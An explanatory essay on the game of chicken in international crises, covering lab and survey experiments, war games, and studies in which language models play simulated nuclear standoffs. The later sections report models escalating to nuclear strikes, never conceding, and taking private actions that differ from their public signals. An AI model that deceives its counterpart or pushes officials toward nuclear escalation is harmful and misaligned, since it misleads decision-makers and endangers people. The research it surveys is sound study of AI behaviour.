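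Governments are groups, and groups may play chicken differently from individuals. In *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken* (Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir, 1996), people played a two-person game, a game among four individuals, or a game between two teams of two. They played repeatedly, and before each round they could signal whether they meant to cooperate.

The teams were considerably less cooperative than the players in either of the other games. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the team structure, in which players play chicken with their own teammates as well as with the other side. The number of people is unlikely to explain it, since the four individuals had just as difficult a coordination problem. A cabinet or an alliance may face a similar problem when its members disagree about who should make the sacrifices a compromise requires,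 although a team of two volunteers has no leader who can settle the matter.

Signaling did not remove the gap between teams and individuals. Players could signal in all three games, so the comparison does not show whether signals helped. Messages that are easy to send may achieve little in chicken, because a bluffer can send them too.

A neutral third party can help by telling players which of them should yield. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin in each round of the snowdrift game and announces who has to shovel. The player told to shovel would get 100 by obeying and nothing by refusing, if the other player doesn't shovel. The other player has no reason to shovel if the first one obeys. If both follow the announcement, each would earn 200 a round on average, well above the 145 that the students in Lausanne earned.

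In 2010 the economists John Duffy and Nick Feltovich tested whether players in a game of chicken would follow private recommendations. Players did so only if obeying was in each player's interest and the advice promised more than they could get in equilibrium without it, so a mediator's authority alone was not enough. A coin toss is also much easier to accept when a few francs are at stake than when territory is, and a state that loses the first toss may doubt that it will ever get its turn.

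### Money, stories and losses

Colman tested whether people treat a table of numbers like a real decision by dividing 80 players among four versions of the same game. One group saw only a payoff table and played for points. Two groups played for money, one to win it and the other to keep as much as possible of a sum they had already received. The fourth group imagined running one of two firms that sent vegetables to an island. Air freight was faster, but if both firms used it, the airport would hold the combined cargo for a later plane and both would earn little.

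| Version | Share of choices to yield |
|---|---|
| Real money to win | 51% |
| Real money to keep | 43% |
| Points in a payoff table | 35% |
| Vegetable story | 31% |

Colman expected the story to encourage risk because people admire risk-taking in business. The story group did yield least often, but only its difference from the group with money to win was statistically significant. The story group played for imaginary profits, so the lack of real money may explain that difference. Its rate of yielding was only four percentage points lower than that of the payoff-table group, which also played without money.

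The results fit the idea that people become more cautious when something real is at stake, even a little money. Colman expected people to be more careful with money they already had, but players who could lose such money yielded somewhat less than players trying to win money, though the difference could easily be chance. If the difference is real, it would matter in disputes such as the one over Taiwan, where Chinese leaders thought that yielding meant losing something already theirs.

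Colman also asked players after every round how satisfied they were. Their payoffs accounted for only about half of the variation in their answers. Many were annoyed with their partners, whom they called selfish, stubborn or pig-headed. The payoffs an experimenter sets therefore don't fully measure what each outcome is worth to a player. For example, someone who enjoys beating a stubborn partner may not rank the outcomes in the order that defines chicken.

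### Why a laboratory crash is different

Players in these experiments lost little by crashing. In Santa Cruz, they earned an average of $17 for about 75 minutes, including a $5 fee for showing up. A crash there paid nothing, only 3 less than yielding alone, while standing firm against someone who yielded paid 6 more than yielding too. With these payoffs, the equilibrium includes a crash in 44% of encounters, compared with one in ten thousand in the earlier example with the worst crash. The evidence that behavior matches theory well therefore comes from games in which crashes are common. Testing a prediction of one in ten thousand would take tens of thousands of games, and the experimenter still couldn't make the crash a disaster.

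The players could also learn from crashes. In Santa Cruz, they could stand firm, see their earnings fall and switch a second later. Oprea and colleagues tested a theory in which groups reach equilibrium through this kind of adjustment. Two nuclear powers can't learn how firm to be by fighting repeated wars.

Nearly all the players were students, who may behave differently from leaders if leaders reach power partly because they are unusually willing to take risks or good at judging opponents. None of these experiments compared students with diplomats or generals. The effects of a game's structure, such as the fall in crashes when players have separate roles, seem more likely to apply to leaders than any particular rate of yielding.

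In most of these games, the players also didn't know who their partner was, and no audience would punish them for yielding, so they had less reason to stand firm than a leader who has made a public threat.

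## Survey experiments on threats, backing down and saving face

Survey experiments offer a more direct way than laboratory games to measure how much a leader would suffer for backing down in public.

### Why a public threat might be believable

Any government can say it will fight, so an opponent learns little from words alone. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) argued that a public threat is more informative because a leader who makes one and then backs down incurs an audience cost. He modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues.

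A leader who has no intention of fighting will try to avoid this cost, so accepting it is evidence of resolve. The threat can also change what the leader wants to do. In the payoff table at the start, yielding alone is worth −1 and a crash −10, so an audience cost of more than 9 would lock the leader in by making the crash the better choice. An opponent who sees this in time should yield, but if both leaders lock themselves in before either yields, they will fight. Even an audience cost of 2 raises the risk a leader will accept from 18% to 36% on Powell's measure of resolve.

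Sechser found no sign in his data that audience costs make elected leaders' threats more effective, but surveys test whether voters mind empty threats, which is an earlier step in the argument.

### How much people dislike an empty threat

In Michael Tomz's 2007 experiment, the best known, some respondents read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others read about one who threatened force and then backed down. The audience cost in such experiments is the difference in average approval between the two groups (Duck of Minerva, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, 2019). Random assignment avoids a problem with historical cases, where leaders choose when to make threats.

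Tomz found high audience costs even after allowing for respondents' views on the policy itself. People who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility or incompetence. According to Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Tomz found that audience costs were higher once fighting had begun, but found no evidence that a show of force beforehand raised them. If so, presidents can't gradually increase their audience costs by moving troops, as Fearon's model assumes they can.

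The simple comparison also mixes different complaints. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, pointed out that people may punish a president for breaking a threat (an inconsistency cost) or for threatening force in the first place (a belligerence cost). Suppose 60% of people approve of a president who stays out, 52% of one who threatens and then fights, and 40% of one who threatens and then backs down. The simple comparison would give an audience cost of 20 points, but eight of those points reflect dislike of the belligerent policy and only 12 reflect dislike of the broken threat. Only the inconsistency cost gives a leader a reason to carry out a threat already made.

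Duck of Minerva adds that people dislike inconsistent politicians in any field, so their answers may have little to do with the country's reputation. One way to check is to test how people react when a president breaks a promise to stay out of a conflict. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In*, found that Americans punished a president for this, though less than for abandoning a threat. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022) repeated the experiment in summer 2021 and found only the penalty for abandoning a threat. Dislike of inconsistency therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless people judge inconsistency differently when the president ends up using force.

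Party loyalty does not seem to remove the penalty. *Is There a Trump Effect* reports an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump.

### The shortage of historical cases

If audience costs are this large, history should include leaders who were punished for backing down, or opponents who yielded because they expected the leader threatening them to be punished for backing down. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for such cases in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that had opposed using force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat.

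Polls don't show that the British or French public punished their leaders for backing down in the Suez crisis of 1956, which should have been an easy case for the theory. Britain and France gave Egypt a 12-hour ultimatum to accept their troops along the Suez Canal, attacked when Egypt refused, and stopped within days after the United States threatened Britain's finances. In a British poll that September, 49% had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34% had supported it. After the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. Eden soon resigned because of ill health, but his party won a larger majority in 1959. Approval of the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March.

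President Jimmy Carter lost support during the Iran hostage crisis of 1979–81, when his threats failed to free American diplomats held in Tehran. But 58% of Americans already wanted stronger action in January 1980, three months before he threatened military action to free the hostages. Snyder and Borghard conclude that voters punished Carter for a policy they considered weak, and would probably have done so even without the threat.

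They suggest several reasons why audience costs matter so little. Leaders usually keep their threats vague, and voters care more about the policy and the country's honor than about whether a leader's actions match earlier words. Foreign opponents may not think about audience costs at all, or may conclude that a democracy's politics make its threats less believable. For example, an adviser to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, recalled that films of an antiwar rally in London persuaded Nasser to drop his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and, according to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, found no evidence of audience costs in them.

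Defenders of the theory reply that this is a selection effect. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) describes the usual argument that if the costs were large enough to observe, leaders would foresee them and never back down. This is a good reason not to test the theory by counting punished leaders, but it doesn't explain why records of crises show so few signs that opponents worried about the other leader's voters. The surveys and the histories can both be right if people dislike it when a researcher describes a leader breaking a clear threat, but leaders seldom make clear threats and voters also judge them on other things.

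### Explaining a retreat

Leaders can also reduce audience costs by explaining why they changed course. In 2009, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz gave Americans scenarios in which a president made a threat and then backed down. They found that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president cites new information that makes backing down prudent.

In China voters can't remove the national leadership, but many analysts think that nationalist opinion makes it harder for the government to compromise. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down*, tested ways around this in a 2015 survey experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They measured how much people approved of a leader who made concessions, and used this as a baseline for five other versions of the retreat:

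| How the leader backed down | Approval compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Promised economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
| Appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country | Higher |
| Cited the cost of conflict to China's development | Higher |
| Accepted United Nations mediation | Higher |
| Yielded to American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks |

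Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains China's leaders, American threats could make it even harder for them to back down. A threat can still work, because it also makes standing firm more dangerous. Suppose standing firm is worth 1 if it succeeds and −10 if it leads to war, and an American threat raises the chance of war from 5% to 25%. The value of standing firm falls from 0.45 to −1.75. If yielding is still worth −1, the leader should now yield. But if the humiliation of yielding to a threat lowers that value to −2, the leader should stand firm.

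The four successful explanations made a retreat more popular than it would have been without them, but not necessarily as popular as standing firm. A leader can also choose which explanation to give, and if Washington made its threat privately, the public may never learn that it influenced the decision. Quek and Johnston's finding is therefore a stronger argument against *public* threats than against threats in general. The same reasoning supports private concessions, such as the American promise in 1962 to withdraw missiles from Turkey.

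Kai Quek and other colleagues have since tested how an opponent affects a government's ability to save face, according to abstracts on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. In a 2024 article, Quek and John Koo used the trade war between the United States and China to test "win frames", in which a government presents its own retreat as a victory. Some of these frames reduced public disapproval of the Chinese government for backing down, but the effect could weaken if the United States used the same language, even when it was the one backing down. Two governments that both need to claim victory may therefore do better to issue separate statements that don't contradict each other, as India and China did at Doklam.

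Another 2024 article, based on experiments in Japan about the country's dispute with China, found that explanations which helped a leader at home generally did not repair the leader's reputation abroad. This is a drawback if, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found, yielding invites new challenges.

In a 2022 experiment, Quek found that an opponent can make backing down less damaging to a leader by offering reassurance, appealing to norms or making a counterthreat. The counterthreat finding seems to conflict with the Chinese results, in which yielding to a threat made the leader less popular. People may see a counterthreat as a good reason to avoid war in one dispute and as an insult in another, so neither result supports a general rule.

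### When pressure provokes the public

Threats are supposed to weaken opponents' resolve by making resistance worse for them, but they can also make people angry. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang tested this in *Coercion and Provocation* (2019) with 1,761 Americans recruited online in 2016. Everyone read about a dispute over whether American forces could operate in the East China Sea. One group read nothing more, while another also read that China had shot down an American plane and killed its pilot.

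| Respondents willing to | No incident | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Use military force | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic costs | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some military deaths | 27% | 38% |

An attack also gives people information about China's aims, which could be a sensible reason to become tougher. To separate this from anger or concern for honor, the experiment had two more groups read about a Chinese plane making dangerous passes near an American one. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. The two groups had similar beliefs about China's intentions and military strength, but support for using force was 58% after the collision and 46% after the near miss. A fifth group read that a pilot had died in a storm on a routine patrol, and this death had no detectable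 effect on resolve. A pilot's death seems to have increased resolve when people could blame it on an opponent's pressure.

The collision's effects on willingness to accept deaths or a risk of war were too small to distinguish from chance. Even after the attack, only 6% would accept any risk of war, however high, up from 3% without an incident. The experiment shows that an incident can increase support for force, but not that most people would accept a major war afterward. It didn't test the effect of an apology or of a threat that killed nobody. Dafoe and colleagues cite historical cases in which apologies calmed a dispute, including the one after an American and a Chinese plane collided near Hainan in 2001, and suggest that an apology lets the injured side save face.

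*Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that in China, leaders who complained of foreign provocations faced more disapproval if they then failed to act tough. A government that stirs up anger to gain leverage may therefore find it harder to accept a compromise later.

### A believable promise to stop

Schelling thought that a compellent threat also needs an assurance. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a challenger's threats more believable but its promise not to demand more later less believable.

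In 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. Respondents read that either China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region, and that China had either kept to a five-year-old territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more. The table shows the average effect of each detail. The first two columns use five-point scales and the last uses a four-point scale.

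| What respondents read | Belief in China's threat | Belief that China would stop if the US complied | Resolve to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China was stronger | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China had kept its deal with Vietnam | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Respondents were about 13% less willing to resist when China had kept the earlier deal, and they did not see its threat as weaker. This supports the argument about assurances. It only partly supports Sechser's explanation of why stronger challengers fail more often, because greater power reduced resistance overall in this experiment. Cebul and colleagues suggest that power might backfire when the threat is already believable, because more strength then mainly makes the challenger's promise less believable.

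Libya's experience shows why such promises can be hard to trust. Before dismantling his nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar al-Gadhafi asked for and obtained an American promise not to seek his overthrow. Eight years later, American forces intervened against his government.

Reminding people of reassuring facts may not be enough either. In a 2025 article, Quek and Mark Bell reported on surveys conducted in the United States and China in 2020 and 2023. Asking people to consider trade ties, nuclear weapons or how their own country looks to the other side did not easily make them feel less threatened.

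### How experts and foreign publics react

Surveys of ordinary citizens are suited to studying audience costs, but officials and their advisers decide how to respond to another country's threats. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (Chubb 2024) surveyed 799 international affairs experts, including former officials and policy advisers, about a hypothetical crisis with China. At first, China handled the crisis privately, and American experts were the most confident that it would back down. Chubb then added Chinese public opinion to the scenario.

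American, British and Australian experts were more likely than those in six Indo-Pacific countries to raise their estimates of China's resolve, as audience-cost theory predicts. But Chubb's report found that Chinese publicity was more likely to push experts towards approving a military response and standing firm than towards caution and compromise. Many of these experts seem to have taken the signal seriously and still favored resistance, whereas a chicken player should swerve if the opponent can't.

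Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings*, analyzed a survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries. People who thought China was militarily and economically strong also tended to think it was more resolved, but dislike of China predicted that belief about as well as perceived strength did. The survey can't show which came first, since people may dislike China because they expect it to stand firm. If dislike shapes these judgments, a show of resolve will most impress the people least willing to compromise.

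### What a vignette can show

A vignette (the short story respondents read) can show that a detail changes people's judgments when everything else stays the same, but not how much that detail would matter amid weeks of news, opposition speeches and worries about prices. The story also draws attention to a broken threat that real voters might barely notice, as Snyder and Borghard point out. And a fall in approval on a questionnaire doesn't mean the leader would lose an election.

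*To war or not to war*, a paper on the Senkaku dispute, notes that the land never changed hands in earlier experiments on territorial disputes. Those experiments' results may therefore not apply to an important kind of crisis, in which a leader has to accept a fait accompli.

Cebul and colleagues cite research suggesting that policy-makers are more patient than the general public and better at anticipating an opponent's moves. They expect power and reputation to affect policy-makers in the same direction as their survey respondents, though perhaps by a different amount. They found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policy-makers, although these people had no soldiers or careers at risk.

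A leader under pressure also acts on a guess about how the public will react, while surveys usually measure the public's reaction rather than the leader's guess. Even if a survey had shown that most Americans would forgive Robert Kennedy for the missile trade, it could not have changed what he did unless he saw it and believed it.

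## Simulated crises played by people and by language models

Unlike survey respondents, who judge a single decision, players in a crisis simulation must also make the next one after seeing how the opponent reacted.

### How a crisis war game works

In a typical crisis war game, each team plays a government. The organizers describe a crisis, the teams discuss it and submit their moves, and a control group decides what happens next and adds new events, called injects, to increase the pressure. In *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, for example, an American destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces block the ships that try to help it. A team of people played the US officials who had to respond, and NSI staff played China.

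In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that much of a war game's value lies in how and why the players reach their decisions, so the organizers need to question them afterwards. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) gives an example from a closed simulation in the 2010s with American and Chinese players. The Americans moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The move alarmed the Chinese players, who thought the carrier was now harder to hit and ideally placed to attack. After a real crisis, historians may wait decades for records that reveal such a misreading. But a single game can show only that leaders could make this mistake, and can't measure how often they do.

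### Why human players hold back

RAND, an American research organization, ran some of the first political-military games in the 1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and its social scientists held back. The result of a war game can therefore depend heavily on who designs and plays it.

Senior American officials were also reluctant to use nuclear weapons in crisis games, even against opponents that had none. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) documents this with declassified records of 26 games that members of the US strategic elite played during the Cold War. The players feared retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Only the fear of retaliation fits the logic of chicken, since a player who avoids nuclear weapons because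 conventional ones would work better hasn't swerved.

Because nobody dies in a war game, the players had less to fear from escalation than real leaders do, which makes their restraint more striking. But they played in front of colleagues and may have wanted to look responsible.

Pauly's games had different scenarios and players, so the effect of any one feature is hard to isolate. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran the same crisis repeatedly with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a secret cyber weapon that could disrupt its opponent's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one.

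Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use their nuclear weapons before they lost control of them. Teams that had the cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the opponent's nuclear forces. A team that thinks it can disarm its opponent no longer expects mutual disaster if neither side yields, so it has less reason to back down. Vulnerability had a slower effect. It encouraged teams to automate their nuclear forces or let subordinates launch without further permission, and either step makes an accidental war more likely.

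Players may also take more risks when they are losing. *Confronting Armageddon* (republished by The Republic of Agora, 2024) describes 15 runs of a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and the Chinese team thought defeat might end Communist Party rule. These players resemble the leaders in Lebow's cases, who felt that backing down would leave them in intolerable danger. The report recommends offering China ways to save face. Three of the 15 games ended in a nuclear catastrophe, but that is not an estimate of the real risk, because every game began with an invasion and the researchers wanted to study nuclear use.

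### The first experiments with language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play the same crisis hundreds of times at little cost. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment that tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model controlled eight invented countries and, every turn, chose actions for all of them from a list that ran from negotiation to nuclear attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models escalated and some fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

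Rivera's team had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional US–China crisis, with no nuclear options, to 214 national security experts and to language models from OpenAI. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Whether the researchers described the players to a model as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When a model wrote out a discussion among the players, they agreed with each other far too easily. A cabinet simulated this way lacks arguments like those among Kennedy's advisers in 1962.

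Elif Akata and colleagues had language models, including GPT-4, repeatedly play simple games with payoff tables and no crisis story. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but worse when players had to coordinate on an outcome that favored one of them. GPT-4 often failed to take turns with a partner who alternated, though it improved when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Chicken poses a similar coordination problem, which most students in the snowdrift experiment also failed to solve.

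### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known of the newer experiments. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented countries resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with more nuclear weapons on one side and a larger army on the other.

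Each turn had three steps. A model first assessed the situation, including its opponent's credibility and its own judgment. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. The other 21 rose from diplomatic protest through conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne numbered the options for scoring but gave the models only the descriptions. Once a side reached the nuclear part of the ladder, each of its moves had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised it by up to three steps, and only that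 side was told it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the public signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

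The win counts leave out the games a model played against itself.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or a higher one. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher levels, a threat to destroy cities and a final warning, are only threats. Payne reports three cases in which a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three separate games, and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the share of games with actual nuclear use would be 81%. That is still far higher than Pauly's records would lead one to expect.

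All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident raised a less extreme choice to the top of the escalation ladder, which is the loss of control that Schelling warned about. In one case, it had ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets.

### Deception and yielding

Claude usually did what it had signaled when the stakes were low. When they were higher, it acted more aggressively than it had signaled in 60% to 70% of cases, and its opponents didn't adapt, although they could see its record. Gemini was hard to predict whatever the stakes. GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it had announced, so its opponents learned to ignore its warnings, and it then sometimes escalated sharply near a deadline. This pattern may not have been deliberate. The game also encouraged deception, because each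 turn the models had to give a public signal and choose a private action, and the two did not have to match.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic one when it was losing. Models de-escalated only by using less force. The mildest action they chose, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of choices. For the side that started the crisis, this arguably counts as yielding, since it means giving up the attack.

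Threats seldom made the opponent back off. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent's next move was less aggressive after 27% of them. The rate in Sechser's historical data is higher, at 41%, but the two can't be compared directly because Sechser counted full compliance with a demand, however long it took.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it played against itself in a game without a deadline. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game ran for its full 40 turns, although one side was slowly losing ground. So the rules did not force every game to escalate.

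### Why deadlines changed the outcome

GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In a 15-turn contest over mining rights, it used a nuclear weapon on the last turn and won. Its stated reason was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

Unlike the deadline in an ultimatum, the deadlines in these games came from the scenario and applied to both sides, and whoever held more territory when time ran out won. A side that was behind on the last turn therefore could not make its result worse by escalating, and its opponent had no chance to retaliate. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon on the last day of an ultimatum would still have to face the consequences afterward.

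The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would mean the end of the player's government. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Running each story both with and without a deadline would help separate them.

### What the game rewarded

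The rules largely explain why nobody yielded. Each turn, the side that chose the higher step on the ladder gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring had no penalty comparable to the −10 that both drivers get in a crash. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Every game had a winner, including those in which one side launched an all-out attack.

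The simulation differs somewhat from chicken, and Payne compares it to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models never saw the scores for each option, but they saw how territory changed after each turn. Some prompts also included an explicit warning that backing down would bring disaster. A model's refusal to concede under those instructions is weak evidence that it would refuse when yielding was the sensible choice.

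In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations, and avoided it again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when Red was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

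League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the open aims or the lack of a menu explains why their results differed from Payne's. Still, the contrast between their own versions suggests that a model's instructions may matter more than any general tendency to escalate.

Training may also affect how the models behave. Panda and Reddie point out that models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, much of which is about threats and resolve. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they voice many of their doubts only in closed meetings. This explanation is plausible but hard to check because companies disclose little about their training data.

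The same problem makes the models' output weak evidence for the theories. Payne finds support for Schelling's ideas about commitment and Jervis's work on misperception in what the models wrote. But the models have almost certainly learned from texts that discuss Schelling and Jervis, so they could be repeating the theories. Egyptian or Soviet leaders who behaved as Schelling predicted without having read him provided better evidence.

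### Asking for one decision at a time

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They put each prompt to eight models five times and shuffled the order of the answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

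In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2. A 2% chance of nuclear use per decision would add up to about 20% over eleven independent decisions, the average length of Payne's deadline games, but GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in all of its deadline games. The number of turns therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the two studies' results. Most of it probably comes from differences in the opponent's moves, the rules and the prompts.

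The country a model advised affected its answers more than the extra sentences did. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike raised the share by at most about 8 percentage points. The differences between countries may reflect their nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use against a conventional attack, and models advising China often cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

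The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officials who asked the same question could get very different advice. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The main study left out some sensible answers. The models could only cooperate or refuse, so the results probably make them look less willing to compromise than they are. When the researchers repeated a small sample of questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 19% of crisis answers and in 14 of 24 arms control answers. In all 14, they proposed conditional cooperation instead.

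### Games about AI rivalry

RAND has a tabletop game called Breakwater about AI rivalry between the United States and China. It has also run a separate series of exercises in which people respond to crises over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions in this series, using nine scenarios. The exercises are meant to prepare decision-makers, not to predict what they will do.

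*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which the United States and China race to build AGI. Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they thought AGI was. Those who expected whoever built it first to gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures.

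The rules of Payne's games enforced a deadline, whereas the players in the RAND exercise argued about whether one existed. If real officials do the same, a disputed forecast could lead a government to start acting as if it were in an acute crisis. However, the exercise recorded recommendations, and people may recommend bolder steps in a two-hour session than they would take in office.

### Rival governments and their AI advisers

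Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the people who would manage a real crisis. Lamparth's comparison supports this, since the models differed from the experts even in the same scenario. Payne's 95% is therefore no reason to think two governments are more likely to use nuclear weapons.

The way language models play these games could be a reason to worry about the advice governments receive from them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues, but a model could still help write the options a leader sees. A leader might ignore an aggressive recommendation, or might consider making a nuclear threat more seriously after seeing it listed among reasonable options. To find out, researchers would have to give human teams advice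 from a model in some games and not in others, and compare what the teams did. None of the experiments with language models described here did this.

The companies behind the models in Payne's tournament have since released newer ones, which may behave differently. An official who wants to rely on a model's advice should therefore test that model with the same instructions and documents it would have in a real crisis. Payne's results suggest asking each question both with and without a deadline, and those of Jensen and colleagues suggest asking it several times.

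## How a slow AI race differs from an acute crisis

The United States and China are competing to build and use advanced AI, but neither has given the other an ultimatum. Their rivalry also does not meet the ICB project's definition of a crisis. Leaders may see a threat to basic values, but they have not acted as if time were short or a war over AI were likely. The share of past crises that became wars is therefore a poor guide to the current rivalry, though it would become relevant if the race led to a confrontation.

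### Six differences

| | Acute standoff | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | An ultimatum or an approaching force limits the time to decide | No agreed date or finish line |
| Seeing the other side yield | Ships turn back or tanks leave | Research can slow down or continue out of sight |
| Reversing a concession | Troops can often return, though perhaps to worse positions | A pause can end at any time, but nobody can take back shared knowledge |
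| The disaster | Usually war | Domination by the rival, an accident, misuse, loss of control over AI, or war |
| Who decides | Mainly political leaders and military commanders | Company executives, researchers and investors as well as governments |
| Warning | Usually a visible trigger | Years of visible progress, but perhaps little notice of a critical advance |

Some writers doubt that there is a single race. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre described five separate races between the United States and China. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) don't share one definition of the race, although several describe a competition for some unspecified weapon that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible. RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University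 of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers.

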